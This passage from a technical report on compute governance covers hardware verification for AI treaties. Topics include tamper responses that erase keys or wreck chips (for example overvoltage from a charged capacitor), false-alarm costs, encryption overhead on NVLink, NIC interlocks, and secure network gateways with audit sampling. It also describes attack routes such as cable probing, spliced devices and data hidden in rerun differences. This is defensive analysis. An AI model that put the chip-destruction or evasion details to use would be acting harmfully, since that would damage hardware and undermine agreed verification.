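0.1 mA × 35,000 hours = 3.5 ampere-hours

or about two lithium cells of AA size, which fit easily in a tray. Radio sensing needs more. A radio that drew 100 milliamperes continuously would empty both cells in less than two days, so it could take only occasional readings in transit. A larger battery outside the sealed area could do most of the work. If someone removed it, the inner battery would trigger the response after a delay long enough for ordinary maintenance.

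Capacitors that discharge into the chip suit retrofits because they can destroy the chip without any change to its design. If the components that smooth a GPU's supply have a total capacitance of 10 millifarads and are charged to 0.8 volts, connecting a 1-millifarad capacitor charged to 50 volts would raise the supply to about 5 volts, several times what the transistors are built for. Such a capacitor is only a few centimetres long. At full load, the GPU draws about 1,500 amperes and would use up the added charge in about 30 microseconds, so the tamper circuit would have to act faster than that or cut the GPU's normal load first. Petrie and Aarne report no test of the method.

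Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently when a high voltage is applied. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through the die and make the chip depend on their pattern. A tamper alarm would then close many at once and ruin the pattern. Antifuses take little space, but only the chip designer can add them, and they need a high-voltage source. Petrie discusses a security block that uses antifuses to count licences, and notes that an attacker may be able to disable an external source. For a tamper response, the source should therefore be inside the protected area, with enough stored energy to close the antifuses.

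### The burden of false alarms

Suppose false alarms occur at the rate assumed earlier, one per thousand devices a year, and every alarm destroys the chip. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators would then lose 100 a year. At about $43,000 per GPU, based on the GB200 rack price of $3.1 million, that is $4.3 million a year. Over four years the owner would lose 0.4% of the original hardware, or a fifth to two-fifths of Petrie and Aarne's 1–2% target for all added costs. The interruptions would matter less, because at Lablup's failure rate the same fleet would already need about 3,100 repairs a year.

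Extra sensors and shared faults could make the losses much worse. Petrie and Aarne suggest independent sensors that can each trigger the response, so an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one. But with ten such sensors, each giving one false alarm per thousand devices a year, false alarms would destroy about 1,000 accelerators annually. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these losses, but the system wouldn't respond to an attacker who set off only one. Requiring agreement would also help little if a shared cause, such as a cooling failure, set off every sensor in a rack and destroyed $3.1 million of hardware at once.

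Nobody has yet shown that an AI enclosure can keep false alarms to one per thousand devices a year. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 device-years without a false alarm, for example 3,000 sealed devices running for a year. The ten-day radio test on a single server amounts to 0.03 device-years.

Alarms about workloads should not trigger the chip's destruction. If Kimpson's monitor kept producing one false alarm every 8.8 hours on each GPU, and every alarm destroyed the chip, more than 90% of the fleet would be destroyed within a day.

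### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

O'Gara and colleagues point out that erasing keys is easier than destroying hardware, because the circuit only has to delete information. Erasure needs very little energy and leaves the chip intact. After a false alarm, the operator loses the work done since the last saved copy, and an inspector has to examine the device and register new keys.

Erasure is enough to protect model weights and to support verification, since a device without its key can no longer sign certificates. It doesn't necessarily stop an owner who wants to break the rules openly and doesn't need certificates. To stop such an owner, a designer could make the chip depend on the erased information, for instance by encrypting its firmware or the calibration values for its connections. But Petrie and Aarne warn that if all devices use the same firmware, an attacker needs only one copy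 to unlock them all, and one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building an essential function in reconfigurable circuits and erasing their configuration. This has the same weakness if every chip uses the same configuration.

Destroying the chip is therefore worth the risks mainly for enforcement against an overt adversary. Even then, a designer could reduce the losses by having the first alarm only erase the keys and halt the chip, and destroying the chip only if a different kind of sensor confirmed the attack. The second sensor would have to respond before the attacker could disconnect the capacitors.

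## Protecting fast links between chips without slowing them

Tamper sensors protect only what is inside the enclosure. If each chip or tray has its own enclosure, the rack's busiest cables, which carry the NVLink traffic, run outside the enclosures, and an attacker could reach them without touching a sensor. A probe could copy a model's weights as they passed. A device spliced into the cable could change data, for example by lowering the operation count that one guarantee processor sends to another. It could also connect accelerators that the owner never declared.

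Unless the owner seals the whole rack, the hardware has to encrypt data leaving each chip so that nobody can read it in transit, and authenticate it so that the receiver can detect any change. Both steps take computation and can delay traffic.

### The computing power encryption needs

Petrie and Aarne base their estimate on AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts and authenticates data together. The sender uses a secret key and a counter to generate a stream of random-looking bits, and combines each with one bit of the data. The receiver uses the same key to generate the same stream and recover the data. A second calculation produces a short tag that no longer matches if anyone alters the message. Because the stream doesn't depend on the data, dedicated circuits can prepare it in advance and encrypt with almost no delay, sending the tag slightly later. The sender must never use a counter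 value twice with the same key, or an attacker might be able to work out the key.

The encryption takes 14 rounds of about four operations each, which Petrie and Aarne round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about 25. An H100 can do 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so protecting all its NVLink traffic would take

900 billion bytes × 75 ÷ 1,980 trillion ≈ 3%

of its computing capacity. The same sum gives 11% for the 3 terabytes a second between the chip and its HBM, and 0.5% for 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe. (The paper prints the HBM speed in its PCIe sum by mistake, but the 0.5% is right.) The NVLink speed counts both directions, so the 3% covers decrypting incoming data as well as encrypting outgoing data.

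The table repeats the estimate for newer chips. NVIDIA lists 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training on Blackwell and 35,000 trillion on Rubin. The table uses half those rates as an estimate for 8-bit work. The link speeds also come from NVIDIA, except for Blackwell's HBM, which VentureBeat puts at about 8 terabytes a second.

| Link | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU to its HBM | 11% | 12% | 9% |
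| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | 3.4% | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| GPU to CPU (NVLink-C2C) | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| GPU to other devices (PCIe) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

NVLink's share has fallen because computing power has grown faster than link speed, but the amount of data to encrypt has still quadrupled since the H100.

These percentages are useful for comparing links, but no designer would encrypt them this way. The percentages assume that a GPU's fastest circuits could run AES, but those circuits only multiply matrices. The H100's general-purpose units do about 67 trillion operations a second, and encrypting NVLink would take 67.5 trillion. Even if each operation handled four bytes, encryption would occupy a quarter of those units.

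Dedicated circuits cost far less because every round of AES is the same fixed pattern of substitutions and bit changes. A designer can wire in the pattern, so the circuit never has to fetch instructions or store intermediate results in memory. With a separate stage for each round, it can finish a 16-byte block on every clock cycle. At 1.5 billion cycles a second that is 24 gigabytes a second, so 150 such circuits could handle all of a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic. If each had 1.6 million transistors, which is a generous allowance, they would take up

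150 × 1.6 million ÷ 336 billion ≈ 0.07%

of the chip, or about a twentieth of the share in the table.

### Measured slowdowns on Hopper and Blackwell

Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs already encrypts some of these links, so it shows how much encryption slows work in practice. On the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it protects the connection between CPU and GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that, with confidential computing on, a single H100 took about 21% longer to answer requests with the small model Mistral-7B and 27–30% longer with the larger Qwen3-30B.

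NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe for jobs on eight Hopper GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), it gives one customer the whole group of connected GPUs and treats the NVLink connections between them as private. This keeps out other customers, but it doesn't stop the hardware's owner from tapping those connections with a probe.

Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200s with confidential computing on and off. With it on, the GPUs exchanged data 11–18% more slowly, and a small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. The effect on real work varied widely. The table shows it as lost output for answering requests and as added time per step for training.

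| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Answering requests, one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests, four GPUs, adapted software | 1.5% |
| Answering requests, eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
| The same, with short answers | 14% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 11–13% |
| Training in an 8-bit format, eight GPUs | 24% |

The large slowdown on one GPU comes from its exchanges with the CPU, not from NVLink. Normally the GPU starts its next step while it copies the last result to the CPU, but encryption forces it to wait for the copy to finish. Each command from the CPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test the CPU sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, and the delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Software can avoid most of this by bundling the commands and copying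 results in the background.

Yin and Wang found the same pattern on the newer B300. Matrix arithmetic ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but the server's output fell by 13–27%. Software that lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell model, the RTX Pro 6000, lost about 26% on the B300, because a fixed delay takes up more of a shorter step. The delays will therefore matter more as GPUs get faster, unless NVIDIA or the software's developers shorten them. Copying in the background recovered up to 92% of the loss in some runs with many simultaneous requests. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the standard software and 8.4 seconds when the loader used several encrypted connections at once.

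NVIDIA's test also used adapted software. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but its results for the B300 show losses from 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of requests and the length of the prompts. These losses are close to what Asad and Grunseid measured for similar work. Encryption therefore now slows responses to requests only slightly if the operator keeps the software up to date.

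The slowdown in training is harder to fix because GPUs exchange results throughout each step, and better software doesn't make the encrypted NVLink connections faster. An 11–13% slowdown would add 10 to 12 days to a 90-day training run, or the owner would need 11–13% more GPUs to finish on time. Petrie and Aarne's rough limit on extra cost is 1–2%, rising to 5% if regulations require the protection and 20% if developers' leaders strongly support it. By these limits, the slowdown would be too high for an ordinary regulation but perhaps acceptable under a treaty, while the 24% slowdown for 8-bit training would be too high for either.

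Operators can reduce the loss from encryption by changing how they divide a model between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid split each layer of one model across GPUs, which makes the GPUs exchange results at every layer. The loss in answering requests rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model, whose layers they did not split this way, the loss fell from 11% to 2% as prompts grew. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap. Using fewer GPUs also helped: four B200s produced 94% as much as eight on the same model, with half the encryption loss.

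Power and memory are minor concerns by comparison. The GPUs drew no more power with encryption on, and often drew less because they spent more time waiting. Confidential computing reserved 0.7 gigabytes of each GPU's memory, or about 0.4%.

Both independent studies used servers with Intel CPUs and at most eight GPUs. The Grace CPU in the GB200 NVL72 doesn't support confidential computing, so we can't tell from these results how much encryption would slow a single job running on 72 GPUs.

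### What Vera Rubin encrypts

For the Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA lists encryption for traffic between GPUs over NVLink, between CPUs and GPUs, between CPUs, and between these chips and other devices over PCIe. The rack's NICs can also encrypt what they send to the rest of the data centre.

NVIDIA's list doesn't include the connection between a GPU and its HBM, although VentureBeat writes that the rack "encrypts every bus". Yin and Wang note that on Blackwell, access controls keep other software out of this memory, but the data in it are not encrypted. This is a reasonable compromise, because the HBM connection would take the most resources to encrypt, and its wires are only millimetres long and inside the chip package, where even the smallest enclosure would cover them. However, an attacker who got into the package could still read the weights.

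NVIDIA calls the rack's speed with encryption on "near-native", and its *Confidential AI Solutions* calls it comparable to that of unencrypted models. Buyers should wait for measurements, because NVIDIA also says that Blackwell eliminated the trade-off between security and performance, but Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 11–13% in training. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, so independent tests should soon be possible.

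For governance, it also matters who controls the keys. If the owner is the one under inspection, the guarantee processors have to decide which chips may talk to each other. Petrie and Aarne describe how they could do this:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list, or asks an outside authority for permission and the keys.
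3. It generates a random session key for its own outgoing data and sends this to each receiver, encrypted with that receiver's public key.
4. The receivers can check that the sender has approval, then load the session key into their decryption circuits.

An undeclared accelerator never receives a key, so it can't read the traffic or join the job. Each sender has one session key for all its receivers, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. A rack of 72 GPUs needs 72 keys, compared with 2,556 if every pair had its own. A system of 10,000 GPUs needs 10,000 keys instead of about 50 million.

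The drawback is that every receiver holds the sender's session key. An attacker who broke into one device could therefore read what its partners sent to it and to other devices, and could forge messages from those partners. Each sender could limit forgery by occasionally signing a summary of its past messages with a private key that it never shares.

### Building the interlock into the NIC

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data but doesn't check how the owner uses the chips. An interlock can do both. The guarantee processor can read the data in the interlock's buffer, log operations and block anything that breaks the rules. It can work without information about the accelerator's internal design, so its designers need fewer of the chip maker's secrets and can adapt it to new chips sooner.

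The drawback is that the interlock has to keep up with the link. If it falls behind, the accelerator stalls, whereas the owner only loses some readings when a separate power sensor falls behind. The connection to the HBM, next to the die, is the most demanding.

Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC partly because it handles much less data. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 runs at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. It already has encryption circuits that work at that speed, and processors that operators can program. A NIC is also simpler than a CPU, so it has fewer places for an attacker to find a flaw.

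Several firms make NICs, and operators can replace one without changing the accelerator. Amazon fits its own in its NVL72 systems. Its Nitro cards already separate customers from one another by taking over security tasks from the main processors, so NICs have served commercially as a security boundary for years. The guarantee processor would need only access to the buffer and control over the encryption circuits, and the NIC's designers could keep responsibility for speed.

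Large cloud companies have their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be possible but costly to replace. The interlock also has to match the network speed of new hardware. Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits a second of network capacity, twice the ConnectX-8's speed, so an interlock built for the older card would halve the GPU's bandwidth to other racks.

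### What a NIC cannot see

An interlock on the NIC cannot monitor NVLink traffic inside the rack. A Rubin GPU can send 1.8 terabytes a second over NVLink and 0.2 through its NICs, so the interlock can monitor at most a tenth of what leaves the GPU. If 72 GPUs train a model together without using the network, it can monitor almost none of their traffic.

How much this matters depends on the limit. By the assumptions in the table above, a Vera Rubin rack can do 1.26 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second. Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁶ operations, a figure Petrie and Aarne use as an example. If the rack kept 40% of that capacity busy, it would need

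10²⁶ ÷ (1.26 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) ≈ 2 × 10⁸ seconds

or about six years to reach the cap alone. Anyone trying to break this rule in a useful time would need many racks, which would have to exchange data through their NICs. A lower cap is different. One rack has nearly a third of the 8-bit computing power that DeepSeek used to train V3, so in principle it could repeat that run in about six months without sending anything through an interlock.

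One solution is to seal the whole rack and treat its NICs as the only way for data to enter or leave. The guarantee processors could then count against the cap the work all 72 GPUs would have done at full speed since the last reset. This would overstate how much work an honest owner had done, but it would need no sensor on NVLink. If the enclosures are smaller, the designer needs another guarantee processor that can monitor the NVLink traffic or one that controls the NVLink keys.

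The NIC could also inspect the GPU's memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential computing still blocks direct transfers between NIC and GPU on the B200. Data for another server must pass through the CPUs at both ends, over the slow encrypted path. TDISP, a standard that lets a device such as a NIC join the protected area, should restore the direct path, and NVIDIA lists it among Vera Rubin's features. But if the GPU encrypts its data before sending it to the NIC, the interlock won't be able to read it unless the guarantee processor has the key. Confidential computing also disables detailed profiling of the GPU's work, because the readings could leak secrets, so a guarantee processor that relied on them would need an exception.

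The operation log can also slow the links. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators is about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. The log would add 3% to a one-gigabyte message but double the size of a 30-megabyte one. Sending it at 100 gigabytes a second takes 0.3 milliseconds. If an interlock handled many small messages, it would be better to send only the entries that had changed.

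An owner could split a forbidden training run into several jobs that look unrelated and pass results between them as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne suggest that deliberately delaying outside data by a few seconds might make this too slow to be practical. At 100 gigabytes a second, a two-second delay would need a 200-gigabyte buffer, which is more memory than a B200 has, so the interlock would also have to limit how fast outside data could enter. A network tap could not impose the delay or the limit, because it only copies traffic.

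### Switches that compute

Encryption works best when only the sender and receiver need to read the data, but some switches also do arithmetic on the data passing through them. In training, GPUs often have to add up their results and share the total. They can do this by passing partial sums among themselves. With NVIDIA's SHARP technology, each GPU instead sends its result to the switch, which adds the results together and returns the total. NVIDIA says this can cut the traffic for such sums by up to half and speed up work on models split across GPUs by up to 20%.

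A switch can't add numbers that are encrypted with AES, so Petrie and Aarne propose giving switches that do this arithmetic the same protection as the accelerators. The switches could then decrypt the data, add it and encrypt the result. They would hold session keys and unencrypted data, so an attacker who got into one could read or change the traffic of many GPUs. A Vera Rubin rack has 36 of these switch chips in nine trays. An enclosure around the whole rack already covers them, but an owner who seals each compute tray separately needs nine more enclosures for the switch trays.

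The switches have too little computing power for anyone to hide a useful training run in them. All nine trays together can do about 130 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.01% of what the GPUs can do.

A designer could instead leave the switches untrusted and give up the arithmetic they do. On Blackwell, confidential computing already blocks the switch's related function of copying one message to many GPUs, so software has to use a slower method. Anyone reviewing a Vera Rubin design should find out whether SHARP works with encryption on and, if so, which parts of the switch hold the keys.

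Switches that only forward encrypted data require less trust, but they still determine which GPUs can reach each other. Yin and Wang found that a customer on the B300 could not verify the software that manages the NVLink switches or the routes that software had set. NVIDIA's description of what customers can verify on Vera Rubin includes CPUs, GPUs, NICs, firmware, drivers and the customer's own software, but not the switches' routes. An inspector who wants to know which GPUs worked together should therefore rely on records of which devices received keys.

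### Checking a random sample of the traffic

An interlock may be too slow to encrypt everything, particularly if it is an FPGA added to an older server. Petrie and Aarne describe a cheaper substitute that leaves the data unencrypted and authenticates only a random sample:

1. The sender and receiver privately agree on a key and a random seed, which determines the blocks of data that will carry a genuine tag.
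2. The sender attaches a tag to every block, but most of the tags are fake.
3. The receiver checks a random selection of the genuine ones.

An attacker can't tell which blocks are safe to change. Suppose one block in 100 has a genuine tag and the receiver checks half of these, or one in 200 overall. Someone who changes 600 blocks then has a 95% chance of being caught. If each block is 4 kilobytes, that is 2.4 megabytes of data. An owner who used a hidden accelerator to supply part of a training run would have to insert far more than this, so the receiver would almost certainly detect the tampering within a second.

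Authentication takes a third of the work of AES-GCM, so authenticating all of an H100's NVLink traffic would need about 1.1% of the chip's computing capacity by the earlier estimate, and authenticating one block in 100 would need about 0.01%. Adding a 16-byte tag to every 4-kilobyte block also takes up 0.4% of the link's capacity, or 6% with 256-byte blocks.

The scheme has to hide which tags are genuine. If the authentication circuit ran only for genuine tags, its power use could reveal them, so it should run all the time. The receiver also shouldn't react at once to a bad tag. Otherwise, an attacker could buy an identical device, send it altered blocks and learn which changes went unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne suggest partly randomizing the response time.

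Changing a single block is much safer for the attacker, with a 0.5% chance of detection. Some blocks, such as those containing the operation log, are valuable enough to be worth that risk, so the sender should always give them a genuine tag. Petrie and Aarne also warn that partial checks make it much harder to reason about the security of the whole system.

Random checks don't prevent eavesdropping, because anyone with a probe can still read the weights. They suit an agreement about past use when the hardware is older and its owner has other ways to keep thieves away from the cables. They offer much less benefit on Vera Rubin, whose chips already have circuits to encrypt NVLink.

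## Monitoring from outside the servers

Every protection described so far goes into or around a server and takes up some of its cooling, space, power or network speed. Another approach leaves the servers unchanged. Guards and cameras control who enters the building, meters measure its electricity use, and network taps record the traffic on its cables. The GPUs keep their normal cold plates, and technicians can still open a faulty tray if someone watches them. But the operator has to admit outsiders to the site throughout the agreement.

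Treaty proposals already rely heavily on physical access to sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include checks made outside the chips, such as measuring power and network traffic.

### What the guards watch

Cankaya's working paper sets out what a guarded site would need if the operator and the auditor belonged to rival states. Guards or cameras would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the tap cables, who enters and which devices they touch. Sensors would check for radio signals or sounds that the servers should not produce in normal operation, and would send the auditor only an alarm. Inspectors would examine a random sample of the optical parts, sensors and seals.

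The guards only have to make sure that nobody tampers with the servers and that technicians install and wire the equipment correctly, and don't have to examine the silicon. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a three-week desk study, estimates that the parts needed to stop data from bypassing the taps would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster.

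Staffing one guard post around the clock takes four or five people, so ten posts would need about 45 guards. At $100,000 a year each, their wages would add $4.5 million a year. That is a small expense for a data centre worth several billion dollars, but it is more than the price of a GB200 rack. Permanent guards therefore suit a few large sites better than many small ones.

A power meter on the building's supply adds a rough check. It can help confirm that chips the operator declared idle really were idle.

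### How the gateway records traffic

An operator has to send instructions and data into a cluster and get results out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) included a layer of network taps in their overview of AI verification. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, develop the idea into a design for a Secure Gateway Device, which sits on the cables between the cluster and the outside world. If the auditor has a reliable record of everything that passed through, and the operator can later account for all of it, the operator cannot easily get the results of secret work out of the cluster.

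The auditor never receives the messages themselves, only a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in this design, that changes completely if anyone alters the message. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the message. When a model in the cluster answers a customer, the gateway handles the answer as follows:

1. The operator's device and the auditor's device have each chosen random numbers in advance and committed to them. They then reveal the numbers and combine them, so neither side controls the result.
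2. The answer arrives as a series of small packets. The gateway overwrites any technical fields that the sender could have chosen freely, using zeros or the shared random numbers, because those fields could carry a hidden message.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
4. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends the hash to the auditor. Both sides note when it arrives.
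5. The packets continue to the customer. The operator stores their full contents, with a note of which request and answer belong to each hash.

The two sides have to agree how many packets go into each hash. With only one packet per hash, the auditor might be able to guess the contents. A packet often contains a single token (a word or part of a word), and a model has only about 200,000 tokens to choose from. If the rest of the packet were predictable, the auditor could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Grouping 100 packets makes this impossible in practice. Very large groups are also impractical, because if one hash covered a month of traffic, the operator would have to rerun a month of work to check it.

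### Splitters instead of a trusted processor

A gateway built by the auditor might leak the operator's secrets, and one built by the operator might produce false hashes. A processor that both sides trusted would solve this, but Cankaya and colleagues use optical splitters instead. In the simplest kind, two glass fibres are fused side by side, so light entering one leaves through both. A splitter has no software and needs no power, and both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

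The auditor's processor computes the hashes and sends them along a fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the operator a copy. Because the operator has the original messages, it can compute the same hashes and check that nothing else is leaving the building.

The auditor's processor could still hide information in the timing or exact shape of the light pulses. The operator therefore receives the hashes and resends them with its own laser, on its own schedule. A second splitter returns a copy of this signal to the auditor's processor, which can check that the operator changed nothing. Each side uses the same method to confirm that the gateway applied the agreed random numbers.

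With this arrangement, each side has to trust only its own processors and the glass. Cankaya notes that engineers still have to develop a channel that neither state can block or fake, so that an alarm can be raised if the two sides' processors disagree.

### Challenging a random sample

The hashes show nothing about whether the work was allowed. For that, Cankaya's working paper adds a separate auditing room inside the operator's data centre, with no network connection except a few monitored fibres. It contains at least three small computer clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the auditor trusts and one from a third party. An audit works like this:

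1. The auditor picks hashes at random and sends them into the room over a one-way fibre.
2. The operator supplies the stored messages, the model's weights and the details needed to repeat the computation, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together.
3. Each cluster checks that the messages match the hashes, then reruns the computation and compares the result.
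4. Screening software checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
5. The clusters compare their verdicts. A short result leaves the room only if they agree.

An operator who can't produce a message matching its hash fails the challenge. If the rerun gives a different result, the two sides follow the investigation procedure they agreed on beforehand.

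Rerunning a large model takes fast GPUs, which neither side can fully trust. Cankaya proposes pairing the GPU with a small, simple device that one side does trust. The device gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the output that the operator claimed, so the GPU can't fake a match.

If 3,000 random checks find no mismatch, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the records are false, however large the data centre is. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, 0.1% is roughly the work of 100 accelerators, which would take about three years to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run. Random checks can't detect work that was never recorded, so the auditor must also check that the declared jobs add up to the cluster's full capacity.

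Cryptography might eventually replace the auditing room. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. 3,000 such proofs would take 28 A100s about a day. Frontier models are much larger, so the working paper treats this as a backup plan.

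### Delay, storage and cost

Holding packets for the fixed schedule adds between 10 and 100 milliseconds. A model that takes 30 milliseconds per token needs 15 seconds for a 500-token answer, and the customer would hardly notice the delay because it is added once per answer, not once per token. The delay matters more for AI agents that use outside tools. Each call crosses the gateway twice, so 1,000 calls in a row would take up to 200 seconds longer. The same delay would be far too long between GPUs, where a small message normally takes a few microseconds, so the gateway suits only the outer cables.

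For storage, Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with each token wrapped in 200 bytes of formatting:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second

Over a year that comes to 1,260 petabytes, or about 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At €500 each, the drives cost about €22.5 million. According to the paper, this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The auditor would need 200 petabytes to store the hashes if each packet had its own, or 2 petabytes if each hash covered 100 packets.

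These figures are deliberately pessimistic about formatting. If the operator stored three bytes per token and rebuilt the rest when challenged, a year's output would fit in about 19 petabytes. But the estimate covers only answers to customers, and nobody has published what else crosses the edge of a large AI data centre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* allows for 100 times as much traffic at a site with 200,000 GPUs. The tap hardware would still cost only about $885,000, or 0.01% of a $9.3 billion data centre. However, storing a year of that traffic would take more than €4 billion of hard drives at the same price. To avoid that cost, the operator would have to be able to regenerate most of the traffic, for instance by keeping one copy of a file that many servers had downloaded.

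Computing the hashes is easy by comparison. An FPGA that costs about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using 13% of its circuits, which is more than the 320 gigabits a second that the 100,000 GPUs in the example together send out.

Reliability deserves more attention from a buyer. All traffic must pass through the gateway, so a failure cuts off every GPU behind it. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs can earn about $100,000 a day, so most operators would want a second gateway on standby.

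### What engineers have built

Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python but report no hardware demonstration. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, some 8,000 times too slow for their example cluster. They expect the main cost of a demonstration device to be a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing much less. The device could be as small as one AI server, one FPGA gateway and one server for the checks.

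Most of the components exist separately. The German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, in a business where some traders try to hide what they do. Researchers have reprogrammed a network switch to overwrite packet fields and adjust timing on 100-gigabit links, but their design assumes that one party controls the switch and everyone else trusts it. Cankaya's working paper, which came out after the gateway design, still lists a version built directly into FPGA circuits as unbuilt.

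### Leaks and hidden work

The gateway is useful only if data has no other route out of the cluster. An operator who owns the building could try to hide a transmitter or an extra cable there, and the gateway would record nothing unusual. Cankaya and colleagues rely on the guards and sensors to deal with this problem.

An operator could also leak data through model outputs. Rounding differs slightly between runs, so a rerun doesn't always reproduce the original answer exactly. An auditor has to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. The paper estimates that in the worst case, with 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, a one-terabyte model could leak out in under three days. This is far more than the other leaks it considers, so the design depends on making reruns exact. Cankaya has reproduced the results of a 4-billion-parameter model exactly in software, and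 DeepSeek has released software for exactly repeatable runs of a much larger one. An auditor would still have to show that exact reruns work for every model a cluster serves.

The gateway is less effective against work that never leaves the cluster. It makes a secretly trained model hard to get out, but it doesn't stop the training run, and an operator might be satisfied with using the model inside the cluster or sending out a few short answers.

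Taps on the cables inside the data centre would catch some of this. Cankaya estimates that they would add roughly 0.3–0.5% to the cost of the data centre for the storage network and 0.2–1.5% for the optical links between GPUs. On the links between GPUs, the taps could record only random samples. But passive splitters need optical fibre, and the GPUs in an NVL72 exchange data over copper. Tapping copper would require changes to NVIDIA's switches, or extra chips in the cables that each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay. Cankaya expects either option to need at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. If the rack encrypts its traffic, the auditing room would also need the keys. Being unable to monitor traffic inside a rack is a serious gap, because one Vera Rubin rack could in principle repeat DeepSeek's run on its own.

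Regular memory wipes could make it harder to hide a run from monitors outside the servers. A wipe would destroy a secret run's progress unless the operator first saved a copy somewhere else, and that copy would have to cross a tapped cable. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes tests by the company Amodo Design. The auditor sends a starting number, and the machine has to fill its memory with values calculated from it. The auditor then asks for values from random locations, with a deadline too short for the machine to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the values, so it has no room left for anything else.

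The method wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer. The company estimates from speeds measured on a server with H200 GPUs that wiping a GB200 tray would take 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if the tray's disks are included. One wipe a month would take up 0.1% of the tray's time without the disks and over 3% with them, so it would make sense for a site monitored this way to buy trays with little or no disk space. The auditor has to wipe all connected machines at once, or the operator could move the data from one to another.

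### The dispute over trusted chips

Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. One reason is that nobody can prove a chip hasn't been sabotaged. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, which added no circuits and was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Such a flaw also can't be patched once the chip is in use. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust to check nuclear warheads, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single method of verifying chip design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable state.

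The other reason is that new AI hardware takes years to develop. Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the hardware's cost.

This argument is strongest against a guarantee processor inside the accelerator. Such a processor has access to the operator's data and reports to the auditor, but neither side can watch everything it does, whereas both can watch a tap because all its inputs and outputs run through fibre. The low-trust design still partly depends on the supply chain, because each state needs some processors that it trusts. Cankaya acknowledges that securing even those can take years and expensive infrastructure. A country without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally.

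Outside monitoring also requires permanent access to the site, a requirement that better engineering can't remove. A government may refuse access to a military data centre, and access must be renegotiated whenever the operator moves the hardware.

The second weakness is that taps and cameras can't stop an owner who breaks the agreement openly. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutting off the electricity as a reliable last resort, because one switch can stop every chip in a building. But it is reliable only while the authority controls the switch. A state that expelled the guards from its territory could remove the taps, turn the power back on and use a full data centre of unrestricted GPUs. The other side would know at once, but only a restriction built into the chips could stop the state from using them.

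Guards and taps, like seals, don't help at undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding hidden sites will fail before monitoring known ones does, because smaller sites are harder to find. They report that the research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, has located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

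## Estimating how soon protected hardware could be in use

Operators could post guards and fit network taps at existing data centres, but protection inside the hardware would take years. Engineers first have to design and test it. Manufacturers then have to build it into their products, and the protected machines have to replace or outnumber the ones already in use.

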